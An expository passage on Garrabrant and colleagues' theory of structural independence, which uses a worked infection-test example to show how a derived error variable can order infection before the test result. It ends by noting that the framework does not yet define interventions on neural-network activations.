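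Observing one variable can make others dependent, as with a collider. If we know that two coin tosses match, the first reveals the second, so the history of either toss then includes both factors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are statistically independent given it, whatever probabilities the factors have. This extends the corresponding theorem about d-separation to variables that can be calculated from one another.

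To see how this could help with causal inference, consider 1,000 patients who take a test for an infection.

| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 180 | 20 |
| Not infected | 80 | 720 |

If a causal graph contains only infection and test result, an arrow in either direction fits the data. But we can define a third variable, whether the test is wrong. The test is wrong for 10% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones, so errors are independent of infection. Errors are correlated with the result, since 31% of positive results are wrong but only 3% of negative ones.

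Suppose these patterns reflect the structure of the process. Then infection and error have no factor in common. The result and the error together determine whether the patient is infected, so every factor in the history of infection must also be in the history of the result or of the error. Since infection and error share no factor, every factor in the history of infection must be in the history of the result. The result also shares a factor with the error that infection does not, so infection is strictly before the test result.

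The inference relies on the two error rates being equal for a structural reason rather than by coincidence. This extends the faithfulness assumption to calculated variables. If the test were wrong for 10% of infected patients but 5% of uninfected ones, the independence would disappear and the argument would fail, although the infection would still come first.

Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in applying these ideas to neural networks, but they do not develop a method for doing so. Their 2024 framework can represent neurons and the concepts calculated from them in a single model, and it can sometimes put variables in order. But it does not define interventions, so it cannot yet predict what a network will output after someone changes its activations.
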